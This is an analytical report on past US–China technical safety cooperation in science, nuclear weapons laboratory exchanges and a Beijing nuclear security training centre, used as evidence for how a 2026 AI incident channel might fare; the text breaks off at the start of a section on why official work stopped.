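# What Past US–China Technical Safety Cooperation Suggests for AI Safety Engagement

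## The cooperation, the political shocks and how survival is judged

Technical safety cooperation is joint work by specialists of two countries to prevent accidents, theft or misuse of a technology. Unlike a treaty that caps missiles or bans weapon tests, it leaves both sides free to develop the technology. American and Chinese specialists have cooperated this way since about 1980 on nuclear reactors, nuclear materials, infectious disease and aircraft, including during long periods when their governments distrusted each other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents that involve artificial intelligence, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The older programmes are the closest available evidence of how such a channel might fare.

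Rivals cooperate on technical safety because some harms cross borders. Yanliang Pan, a nuclear policy researcher writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, attributes American help with Chinese reactor safety to the belief that "a nuclear accident anywhere is a nuclear accident everywhere". The same reasoning applies to theft, because a thief can use plutonium stolen from a Chinese store in any country. The United States therefore benefits when China keeps full control of its weapons and nuclear materials. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can also spread across borders.

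Safety was never the only motive, though. According to Pan's history, the American reactor company Westinghouse found its first buyer for the AP1000 design in China, and visits to Chinese test tunnels gave the United States data it later used to refine its estimates of Chinese weapon yields. China got training and the beginnings of a nuclear regulator. A programme with several motives may survive a crisis because of the trade or access it brings, so its survival alone doesn't show which motive sustained it.

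Critics object that sharing safety knowledge and doing joint science also strengthen a competitor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), US officials in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to joint projects, which China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. In 2023 a group of lawmakers objected to joint agricultural research that included methods for analysing drone imagery to manage irrigation, as VOA reported in *US, China sign 5-year amended agreement on science and technology cooperation*. Irrigation is among the least harmful subjects for joint research, but the objection had some force because software that analyses aerial images of fields can also be used on other aerial images.

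### The 1979 agreement and its renewal

Most government-to-government science between the two countries takes place under the Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement, which US President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two states established diplomatic relations. The agreement sets general terms, creates a joint commission to plan activities, and leaves the work to agencies. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it covers 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields that include biomedical research, transportation, and nuclear fusion and safety. It permits projects but doesn't require either government to start any. Still, that permission mattered early on. The number of scientific exchanges tripled in 1979, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*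 (Hecker, 2026), an account by a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

The agreement runs for a few years at a time, and the two governments have often renewed it late. In January 2018 they signed the *Protocol Extending the Agreement* (2018) and backdated it to the previous October. That September, during a tariff dispute, they signed the *Protocol Amending and Extending the Agreement* (2018) and backdated it to August. Two six-month extensions followed in 2023 and 2024 while negotiators argued over new terms, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024. On 13 December 2024 the two governments signed a protocol that extended it for five years, backdated to the day of the lapse.

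The renewed agreement is a good deal narrower. It covers basic research between government bodies, in subjects such as weather, oceanography and geology; VOA's list of examples includes tsunami warnings, influenza data, air quality and pest management. The State Department reviews each proposed project, a wider review led by the White House follows, and either side can cancel a project over a "bad faith action" by the other. Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy, in CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a commentary for a Washington think tank, describe three changes to the text, all of which the United States sought:

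- The earlier versions also covered universities and students, and extended to the social sciences and humanities. The new one keeps to the hard sciences and to government work.
- Each government undertakes to help the other's scientists enter, work and leave, and neither should arbitrarily detain them or bar them from leaving.
- An annex provides for transparency and reciprocity in data, a response to the difficulty of working with Chinese data since China's Data Security Law of 2021.

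The US–China science and technology agreement does not cover artificial intelligence. The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024), and ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists AI and quantum computing among these. An agency that wanted to test AI models jointly with a Chinese counterpart might argue that testing is not development. But US officials have also described the exclusion without limiting it to development, and the project would have to pass both reviews. It is safer to assume that AI safety work between the governments needs a different legal basis.

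The five-year term runs to August 2029, and in May 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described "a narrower but continuing framework". The framework can continue even if little cooperation takes place under it. In 2025, Seligsohn and Kennedy found government-to-government cooperation "highly constrained" and expected no change soon. American funding rules may constrain it further. In May 2026 the White House budget office and other agencies proposed a rule that would forbid the use of federal awards to support collaboration with a "covered foreign country", according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts (2026). The law firm Debevoise, in *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026), read the proposal as extending existing limits on bilateral work with China to every federal assistance programme. Congress has barred the budget office from finalising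 the rule, but only through 11 December 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by AIBS, an association of biologists that opposes the rule.

### The shocks

A shock here means a political event that gives at least one government a reason to cut ties, regardless of how well a programme performs. The tests are six such events and one change in the other direction.

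- 1989: Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June. The United States suspended high-level exchanges and arms sales, and Congress soon wrote further sanctions into law, among them a halt to civil nuclear cooperation.
- 1999: A US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo, and in the same month a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs.
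- 2018: The United States imposed broad tariffs, tightened technology controls and heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China. The Justice Department also began its China Initiative, a campaign against espionage that chilled university research until the department ended it in 2022.
- 2020: The pandemic closed borders, set the governments quarrelling over the origin of the virus, and sharply reduced scientific exchange, health work included.
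- 2022: After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August, China cancelled or suspended eight official channels, including military talks and talks on climate change.
- 2025: The two governments fought a tariff war, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need.
- 2026: Relations thawed, with summits in Beijing in May and in Washington in September.

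These pressures differ in kind. The 1999 accusations were directed at the nuclear laboratories themselves, while the 1989 sanctions punished China for something unrelated to any joint programme. The pandemic would have stopped visits even between close allies.

The thaw tests whether work that stopped comes back once leaders are on good terms. The early signs are mixed, as US agencies have tightened research restrictions during the thaw. In July 2026, between the two summits, the Pentagon updated its list of foreign institutions it accuses of problematic activities. Of the 130 institutions listed, 88 are Chinese, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. The additions include Fudan University, whose physicist Yang Fujia had visited Los Alamos with one of the first Chinese delegations in 1978. The same month, the National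 Science Foundation, a main US funder of basic research, announced that researchers on its grants may not collaborate with organisations on Washington's restricted lists. It intends to apply the ban in fiscal 2027, as Hsiao reported in *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (2026). The foundation has since dropped some of its other disputed grant proposals, but McKenzie, in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026), reported in December that research groups were still pressing it to revise its security policies.

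### Continued, moved, stopped

After a shock, a programme can continue, move or stop. It continued if the same work went on. It moved if another channel took over the work, for instance if a university centre or an international body picked up what two ministries had dropped. It stopped if the work ended and nobody replaced it. Each mechanism, such as a training course or a data exchange, is judged separately because "US–China cooperation" as a whole nearly always continues in some form, so an observer learns very little from its survival.

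Some cases are easy to judge. In 2015 TerraPower, an American reactor company that Bill Gates founded, agreed with China National Nuclear Corporation to build its first reactor in China, and the US restrictions of 2018 stopped the plan. Other cases are harder. The lapse of the science agreement in the autumn of 2024 is difficult to count as a stop because the later signature covered the gap. An agreement can also stay in force for years while agencies start nothing under it, in which case the work stopped even though the agreement continued. The US–China Clean Energy Research Center began in 2009 as a ten-year effort, so its term ran out in the middle of the trade conflict, and the date alone does not show whether the programme was completed or cut off.

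Diplomats classify dialogues by who takes part, and these categories help show where work moved. Track 1 is between governments. Track 1.5 brings together officials, often attending in a personal capacity, and outside experts. Track 2 involves only outside experts. A Track 1 meeting can commit a state but needs its permission, so a government that wants to show anger can cancel it overnight. Track 2 meetings are harder to stop, though they can't commit anyone. The tracks overlap because some people take part in more than one. Wolfgang Panofsky, director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, received Chinese physicists there in 1972, advised on China's first large accelerator, and later took part in both Track 1.5 and Track 2 talks on nuclear matters.

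Survival is a low bar for judging cooperation, especially dialogues, because meetings can take place on schedule without making anyone safer. To improve safety, the participants must exchange something useful, somebody at home must act on it, and the action must reduce a real risk. Governments also value meetings for reasons other than safety. Hecker notes that officials in the 1970s valued scientific exchange partly for its symbolism as the two countries moved toward diplomatic relations. Promises made by leaders also still have to be carried out. Four months after the leaders met in Beijing, progress on their trade commitments was uneven, according to ABC News' *Fulfilling earlier US-China agreements is a work in progress* (2026).

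Better evidence would be a change that an outsider can trace to the joint work. Pan describes Chinese specialists who spent months or years at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories in the late 1980s, then took senior posts at home and implemented American safety and security practices. This is stronger evidence than any number of annual meetings, though it is still evidence about practice rather than accidents.

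Accident counts are of limited help in judging a joint programme, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a country would have a serious accident in 2% of years, and a joint programme halves the rate to 1%. The chance of going ten years with no serious accident is then about 82% without the programme and about 90% with it, so such a decade is likely either way.

A programme's benefits can also continue after it ends. China built its controls on nuclear and dual-use exports in the 1990s under American pressure and with American technical help. The controls outlived that cooperation, but China has since used the same system for a purpose the Americans did not intend, threatening the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

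### Reasoning from a few cases

There are seven dates on the list and not many more programmes. The cases are also not independent, because each shock hits every programme at once and programmes share founders, funders and sometimes staff, so we can learn little from statistical tests. A small set of cases can still show that something is possible or disprove a general claim. One programme that continued through a severe crisis disproves the view that none can, though it doesn't tell us how likely the next programme is to survive.

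The sources also have biases. People who ran the programmes wrote much of the history. Hecker, who led the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s, acknowledges that the account is a personal perspective and argues in it against the common American view that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly by theft. Pan's article makes a compatible case, but Pan and Hecker are writing a companion history of civil nuclear cooperation together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Participants know things that nobody else does, and what they report about dates, visits and installed equipment can often be checked. Their judgement that the effort was worth it deserves more caution. Many of the critics are legislators with a position to defend, and they benefit more from a failed or embarrassing project than from a dull success.

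The hardest problem is separating the effects of a programme's design from those of the political climate. When the science agreement was renewed in December 2024, Seligsohn told reporters that its limited scope and stronger safeguards would let cooperation last "through a more difficult relationship". This claim about the design is plausible, but perhaps both governments simply wanted to keep some agreement and would have kept a broader one had the negotiators written it. We cannot test whether they would have.

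Two comparisons help a little in separating the effect of a programme's design from that of the political climate. One follows a single programme through several shocks, so that its design stays roughly the same while the climate changes. The other compares different programmes during the same shock. In 2018, for example, the United States cut off most civil nuclear trade with China but amended and extended the science agreement. The climate was the same for both, so something about the two arrangements must account for the difference. It may have been their design or, equally, their subject, since a power reactor has commercial and possibly naval value and a shared earthquake record has very little of either.

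## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ran a small joint programme on guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control treaties. Participants called it the lab-to-lab programme. It stopped in 1999, and nobody has managed to restart it. Because the subject was extremely sensitive and officials supervised the work closely, the programme is a hard test of the idea that careful design can protect cooperation from politics.

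The fullest account comes from Hecker, who lobbied for the programme as director of Los Alamos and still thinks it was right. Records from other participants and some outsiders support most of his account, but they correct several details and weaken one or two of his judgements.

### From visits to a programme

The contacts began with basic physics. On the 1978 visit to Los Alamos, the Fudan physicist Yang Fujia gave a talk about the surface of a 2,500-year-old sword. Few people, even in China, knew that Yang also had close ties to the country's nuclear weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit Lop Nur, the desert site where China tested its bombs. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. He also passed on a Chinese request for permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised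 use of a weapon, but US officials turned the request down. In 1988 Yang brought five weapons scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

The Tiananmen killings interrupted these contacts only briefly. John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, recalled in an interview with the laboratory that he was invited to China in 1989 but the crackdown prevented the trip, and that Yang invited him again the next year. According to Hecker, a party of five reached Lop Nur in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists and three worked on foreign intelligence, so the American side clearly wanted more than scientific friendship. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the later espionage charges, dates the end of the early contacts to Tiananmen, but the 1990 visit suggests a delay of about a year, followed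 by a quieter period.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American laboratories helped Russian weapons institutes secure their plutonium, which led Hecker to wonder whether China's stores were at similar risk. On a first trip to Beijing in March 1994, Hecker found security at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre, "lax or non-existent".

That May, Yang advised Hecker by fax that a visitor who came as a scientist could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. A visitor who came as an official had to go through the defence science commission in Beijing. Yang specified "no mixing" of the two roles. The academy's director could approve visits and joint work with foreign scientists, but higher levels of the Chinese government made the decision once foreign officials were involved. If an American had mixed the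 roles, the academy would no longer have been able to decide for itself.

Hecker went to China as a scientist in the first week of October 1994. He and four colleagues visited the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan, and its institute in Beijing. The two sides gave talks on theoretical physics, nonproliferation, environmental clean-up and maintaining weapons without test explosions. The hosts were candid, even about Tiananmen, but not about everything. The academy set off a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week, and Hecker did not know it at the time.

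The academy then listed eight subjects for joint work. One was nuclear proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Most of the others were in physics, including lasers, shock waves and computation. Hecker recommended starting with open science to build trust and moving later to the safety of nuclear weapons.

### What the two governments allowed

The programme that followed was much narrower. In a July 1994 letter, Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, had asked the Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, to set up scientific exchanges with China. Hecker says a "stifling" bureaucracy then cut down a broader plan. But Prindle (1998), a project manager at Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, reports in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* that Einhorn had already suggested in that letter confining the work to arms control and nonproliferation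 at first. Other topics would follow case by case. So the laboratories' permission was narrow from the start. The agencies declined to widen it, and the only subject they later added was export controls.

Marco Di Capua, a physicist who worked on the programme at the Livermore laboratory, describes the controls in a chapter of the Stanford critique. Six agencies, chaired by the State Department, approved every subject. A steering committee with one member from each laboratory wrote the work plans. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and briefed American travellers before and after each trip. Members of delegations to China stayed together, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit. The programme was small, paying at its peak for the equivalent of two full-time scientists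 at each laboratory. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the United States paid for much of the parallel work in Russia.

This arrangement formally respected Yang's rule. Government officials took no part in the exchanges, and both sides stressed that the scientists were acting unofficially. But officials decided beforehand what the scientists could discuss, and Hecker thinks the Americans lost the relationship they had built as a result. They could not follow up the research topics from October 1994, and they lost touch with the people who did weapons research. The Energy Department also brought in other laboratories, and China brought in civilian institutes, which diluted the original group further.

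The agencies worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, and several subjects on the academy's list, such as shock-wave physics, are also used in bomb design. Hecker's own history gives some support to their caution. He argues that China wanted to learn how American laboratories work more than it wanted any particular secret, and that this knowledge later helped the academy become a modern weapons laboratory. If so, exchanges in unclassified science would have helped Chinese weapons work even without a leak of secrets.

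China also set limits. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining blasts in both countries, to help monitors of the nuclear test ban distinguish these blasts from nuclear explosions. According to Prindle, the academy answered that the work lay outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, feared that the data would let outsiders calculate the power of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, since the United States did use its data from the test tunnels to make such calculations.

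Workshops to choose topics began in 1996. At one on export controls, held in Beijing in August 1997, scientists from Sandia and Los Alamos explained how American weapons experts help their government decide which goods to control and which licences to refuse. Eighteen academy scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. The workshop is very unlikely to have prompted the new rules on nuclear exports that China issued that same week, but China needed people able to apply them. Afterwards an academy representative argued for a similar role in China, saying "the government has to listen to us." The organisers had also hoped to reach staff from the civilian nuclear institutes, but those institutes did not take part.

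The largest project was a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, outside Beijing, in the summer of 1998. Hecker dates it to June. Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, expected it in July, and Di Capua records its dedication on 21 July, so July is almost certainly right. The teams fitted out a vault-like room containing real nuclear material and showed Chinese officials and plant managers how three tasks work together:

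- Physical protection uses barriers, sensors and alarms to keep intruders out or slow them down.
- Control restricts who may enter and handle the material, and keeps a record of it.
- Accounting measures how much material is present and compares the result with the books, so that a theft by an insider shows up as a shortfall.

China provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring uranium or plutonium without opening the container. The United States provided sensors, a computer to manage entry and alarms, and accounting software. Scientists from both sides also wrote a primer on the subject in English and Chinese.

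Late in 1998, the joint steering committee drew up a preliminary schedule for using one of the techniques at a working Chinese fuel plant. It also planned seismic work with the Northwest Institute, which had refused two years earlier. A few months before it ended, the programme was therefore winning over a reluctant partner and moving toward practical use, without which a demonstration protects nothing.

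### The espionage charges of 1999

The Cox Report is named after Christopher Cox, a California Republican who chaired a special committee of the House of Representatives. The committee began in June 1998 by investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology, and took up security at the weapons laboratories that October. It completed a classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version on 25 May. The committee charged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. Its best-known evidence was a Chinese document that an informant had handed to the CIA in 1995.

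The committee was less specific about the exchanges. It said that senior managers of the academy had used visits to "collect intelligence" and that the visits helped China pick out American scientists to approach. It did not name any secret that had leaked through the programme. The programme could not have been the source of the information in the informant's document, which surfaced before the first workshop. That information could still have leaked during the visits of the 1980s, and the committee also alleged thefts in the mid-1990s but withheld the details.

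US intelligence agencies made their own damage assessment in April 1999. They found that China had run an ambitious effort to collect intelligence on the United States since at least the late 1970s, with the national laboratories among its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report on the suspected thefts, says the agencies also found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this information had probably sped up its weapons programme. According to Hecker, the assessment judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

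A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. The Cox committee had requested this review, as Clinton (1999) noted in *Statement on the Damage Assessment Concerning China's Acquisition of Nuclear Weapons Information*. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel added that someone should separately weigh the contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It wrote that the contacts' value to the United States "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets". The Cox committee had also complained that nobody had ever properly weighed the risks of the exchanges against their benefits. Hecker says the government ignored the panel's recommendation. His history describes the substance of the recommendation accurately, but it credits the panel with findings that the intelligence agencies wrote,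 and a footnote lists three members who were not on the panel.

The Stanford critique objected that the Cox Report gave readers no way to judge how much China had learned from theft and how much from open publications or its own work. It found no case that the unclassified exchanges had caused a security lapse. Di Capua and the critique's editor, Michael May, were hardly neutral, since Di Capua had worked on the programme and May had once directed Livermore. The critique also conceded that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified. But others had doubts too. John Spratt, a member of the Cox committee, called it "a reach" to say that the stolen secrets had put Chinese designs on a par with American ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear proliferation, thought that whatever espionage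 took place had nothing to do with the exchanges, as quoted in 1619 Education's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017).

China's government denied all the allegations and called the charge of theft "a groundless, vicious slander" in a rebuttal republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999). The denial is hard to reconcile with the intelligence assessment. The public evidence suggests that China did spy on the American weapons programme, but it does not show that China used the lab-to-lab programme to do so.

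The programme ended before most of this argument took place. In February 1999, after the committee's first conclusions became known, the Northwest Institute told the Americans that the seismic work would have to wait. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by US officials. Sha Zukang, who ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, then cancelled an appearance at Sandia, explaining that having a Chinese official at a weapons laboratory would only inflame passions. More Chinese cancellations followed. The collapse began three months before the Belgrade embassy bombing, which probably made it worse.

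American politics then made a quick recovery impossible. On 6 March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American physicist there. In December a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts over restricted files he had moved to an insecure computer. Prosecutors never charged him with passing the files to China. After nine months in solitary confinement Lee pleaded guilty to one count, the government dropped the other 58, and the judge apologised. Hecker nonetheless considers the security violations egregious. The case had no evident connection with the exchanges, but it kept Los Alamos and Chinese spying in the news together for more than a year.

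According to Di Capua, the organisers saw from the outset a risk that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme. They designed their controls mainly to prevent real mishaps. No public evidence shows that the controls failed, but neither they nor the narrow choice of subjects protected the programme against an accusation aimed at the laboratories as a whole. That counts against Seligsohn's hope that, under the renewed science agreement, limited scope and strong safeguards will carry cooperation through bad times. It doesn't prove that Hecker's broader programme would have done better, and critics might well have attacked it sooner.

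Other contacts continued after 1999. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with China on civilian reactors, and one of its commissioners visited in the spring of 2001. The academy broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories but still met with American professors and the US National Academies. Experts therefore continued their discussions through other channels, but hands-on work with China's weapons laboratory stopped.

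### Why the revival failed

By late 2003 relations between the governments were good again, and the attacks of September 2001 had given both a reason to worry about stolen nuclear material. In January 2004 Hu Side, who had led the academy in the 1990s, told Hecker in Beijing that the academy wanted to resume. Linton Brooks, head of the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, had already written that the United States was willing. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons development, wanted Brooks to add that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get agreement in Washington to call it legal, but officials there would not call it mutually beneficial, because the Cox Report had left many of them believing that only China had gained. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over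 the refusal.

This part of Hecker's account has good support from other sources. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst then in Beijing, described the same two conditions to the reporter who wrote the article carried by 1619 Education. Zhao also reported a demand that Hecker does not mention, a formal apology for the Cox Report. Bunn confirmed that Washington had been unwilling to send the letter and called both governments "excessively stiff-necked".

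The wording mattered so much to Qian and Hu because of their reputations at home. Chinese media had spread the American charges widely, and according to Hecker much of the public, even friends and relatives of the weapons scientists, came to believe that the scientists had relied on stolen designs. Hecker heard this in private conversations, which nobody can check. Hecker also reports that the government held a gala to restore the scientists' honour. Johnston and colleagues record an event of this kind on 18 September 1999, when China's leaders honoured 23 weapons and missile scientists in the Great Hall of the People, although the stated occasion was the coming fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic.

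American officials had reason to say that their side had benefited. Nancy Hayden, a Sandia specialist who took part, called the exchanges "the only window onto that community". But much of what the United States gained was knowledge of China's weapons establishment, which may have been awkward to acknowledge in a letter to a Chinese general.

Even a signed letter might not have restored the old programme. Washington had been most willing to cooperate on protecting nuclear material, but Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on that and related matters. The academy wanted joint work in basic science. Hu also said that government officials would play a key part in any future cooperation, so the direct dealings between scientists that Yang had described were no longer possible on the Chinese side either. Chinese counterparts had instructions not to use the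 term "lab-to-lab".

Cooperation on nuclear security grew again after 2004, but with China's civilian institutes. Pregenzer, a Sandia scientist, proposed in *Technical Cooperation in U.S* (2011) extending it to military sites, beginning with an exchange of good practice. Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, urged the two countries to reopen the laboratory exchanges with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Neither proposal revived the programme.

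Suspicion in Congress has not faded either. In December 2025 a House report accused the Energy Department of failing to secure its research against China, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. The House report was more specific in at least one respect, describing an American professor's basic research on nitrogen, done alongside work with a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, which Chinese sources credited with breakthroughs in explosives (The Washington Times, 2025). China's embassy dismissed the report as a smear.

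It is uncertain how much safer the exchanges made China's weapons material. Hecker writes that the Americans do not know how far the military sites adopted the improvements made at civilian ones, because they lost direct contact after 1999, but elsewhere in the same history says he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. The more cautious statement fits the evidence better.

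### China's exchanges with Russia

Throughout their exchanges with the American laboratories, China's weapons scientists also worked with Russian weapons institutes. The Russian exchanges began in 1992, about when the American laboratories were making their first contacts in Russia. In May 1993 a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in developing nuclear weapons, and in July the academy's president visited Russia. In June 2020 the academy sent medical supplies to the Russian weapons cities with a letter that mentioned long-standing and continuing cooperation.

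The evidence for these exchanges is thin and consists mostly of Hecker's reading of Russian open sources and remarks that Russian and Chinese colleagues made during visits. The letter shows that the relationship still existed in 2020, but not how much work was going on. Hecker's statement that the cooperation "continues to this day" is somewhat stronger than the letter supports.

Two differences from the American programme might explain why the Russian one lasted. No Russian equivalent of the Cox Report accused the academy of theft, so the exchanges never faced a comparable shock. Russian and Chinese scientists also worked mainly on physics relevant to weapons, which was the academy's main work, and much less on guarding material or controlling exports. One surviving partnership isn't enough evidence to tell which difference mattered more. If it was the content, American laboratories could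 have matched it only by helping China with weapons science, which the US government's controls were set up to prevent.

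## The nuclear security training centre in Beijing

After 1999, American work on Chinese nuclear security shifted from the weapons academy to civilian institutions, where it grew for more than 15 years. Its largest product is the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security, a training complex near Beijing that the two governments built together and opened in March 2016. China still runs the Center, but the official cooperation that produced it has ended, and American specialists now go there for unofficial meetings.

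### Work with civilian institutions

The two countries' nuclear regulators had worked together since 1981, when, Pan writes, the United States began helping China build a safety regulator almost from nothing. Their contacts probably survived the Cox Report because they dealt with civilian power reactors, while the espionage charges concerned warheads. American specialists soon had something to learn too, because the first AP1000 reactors were built in China and they could study the construction before one operated in the United States. Pan adds that the Chinese experience informed the construction of two AP1000 units in Georgia.

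Nuclear security work also had a legal basis that outlasted the scandal. An agreement the two governments concluded in 1997 and 1998 on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology allowed the Energy Department to work with Chinese civilian agencies on guarding nuclear material, accounting for it and controlling exports. It also covered nuclear energy. A joint committee of officials supervised the work and had five working groups by its eighth meeting, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *US, China Hold Joint Meeting to Discuss Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technology*.

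The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which had hosted the 1998 demonstration, hosted another in May 2005, with Los Alamos leading the American side. The teams had fitted out a single room in 1998, but this time, according to Pregenzer, they evaluated the physical protection of two working facilities and built an outdoor field for testing sensors that the institute could keep using. The two sides also held workshops on insider theft and on the "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. Linton Brooks, who was then trying to get the Chinese general's letter through Washington, attended the opening with the head of the China Atomic Energy Authority.

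The next project was to protect the 2008 Beijing Olympics from a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The material could come from the strong radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. Hecker recalls that Chinese colleagues at first thought of nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that persuading them otherwise took several visits and workshops. Hu Side of the weapons academy was an exception. He had asked about joint work on terrorism at the Olympics as early as January 2004.

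American laboratories and Chinese agencies then improved the physical protection of 11 facilities at eight sites (seven by Pregenzer's count) near the Olympic venues. The facilities held radioactive sources with a total activity of 7 million curies (one curie is 37 billion decays per second). Workers also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. These figures measure how much material the project covered, but not how much harder it became to steal. Pregenzer reports that after the Games the Chinese government asked for more upgrades and training courses, so it evidently found the work useful beyond a single event.

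### How the Center works

At the first Nuclear Security Summit, which President Barack Obama hosted in 2010, China and several other countries promised to set up national centres for training people who protect nuclear material. In January 2011, when the Chinese president Hu Jintao visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to build the Chinese centre together. The agreement was a memorandum between the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that runs the American weapons laboratories. The US Defense Department was also to take part, according to Security Magazine's *U.S., China to Establish Center for Nuclear Security*.

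American and Chinese staff on the project described the division of work in *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016). The State Nuclear Security Technology Center, a branch of the Chinese authority, built the complex, hired its permanent staff, and operates and maintains it. NNSA supplied laboratory instruments and helped write the courses, but helped teach them only during "the initial phase of operation". Pregenzer called the project a substantial investment by both countries. China probably paid most of the cost, since it built the complex and employs the staff.

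The complex has classrooms, a dormitory, a firing range, a simulated bunker and a mock nuclear processing plant. Trainees can practise with alarms, barriers and vehicles for moving nuclear material. In the laboratory they learn to measure nuclear material, either from outside the container, as in the 1998 demonstration, or by chemical analysis, which uses up a sample. NNSA provided instruments for both methods, as well as certified reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition used to check the instruments' accuracy.

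Sandia mainly provided the model for the centre. Pregenzer, who worked at Sandia, wrote during the design phase that the areas for testing security equipment would be based largely on Sandia's own. NNSA and the Chinese authority had already held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016), and used them as the basis for the centre's Chinese curriculum. Chinese instructors could then teach it without American help, an important part of the design given what happened later.

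A training centre also gets around Chinese officials' reluctance to let Americans inspect sensitive sites, which had limited the cooperation for years. Participants in a roundtable of mostly American experts noted that by late 2014 joint work had involved only a few visits to sites with weapons-usable material, according to the Stanley Foundation's brief *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*. In a mock plant, an instructor can show how a thief would get past the guards without learning about a real plant's weaknesses. The participants also suggested that weapons laboratory staff could attend events at the Center, where nobody would have to call the contact "lab-to-lab". But Americans who work only at the training centre can't see whether the real plants have changed.

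US energy secretary Ernest Moniz attended the Center's opening on 18 March 2016. The month before, the two governments had held their first talks devoted solely to nuclear security, according to China-US Focus. The Center primarily trains Chinese personnel, but also trains people from other countries in the region. Its subjects include detecting intruders, testing equipment, armed response to an attack and stopping smugglers, according to Thorpe (2026), a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

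### When official work stopped, and why

Official cooperation seemed to be going well for two years after the opening. In December 2017 the joint committee met in Shanghai. The American delegation included representatives from the State and Commerce Departments and four national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia, according to NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2018). China sent representatives from two ministries, the atomic energy authority, and several nuclear companies.

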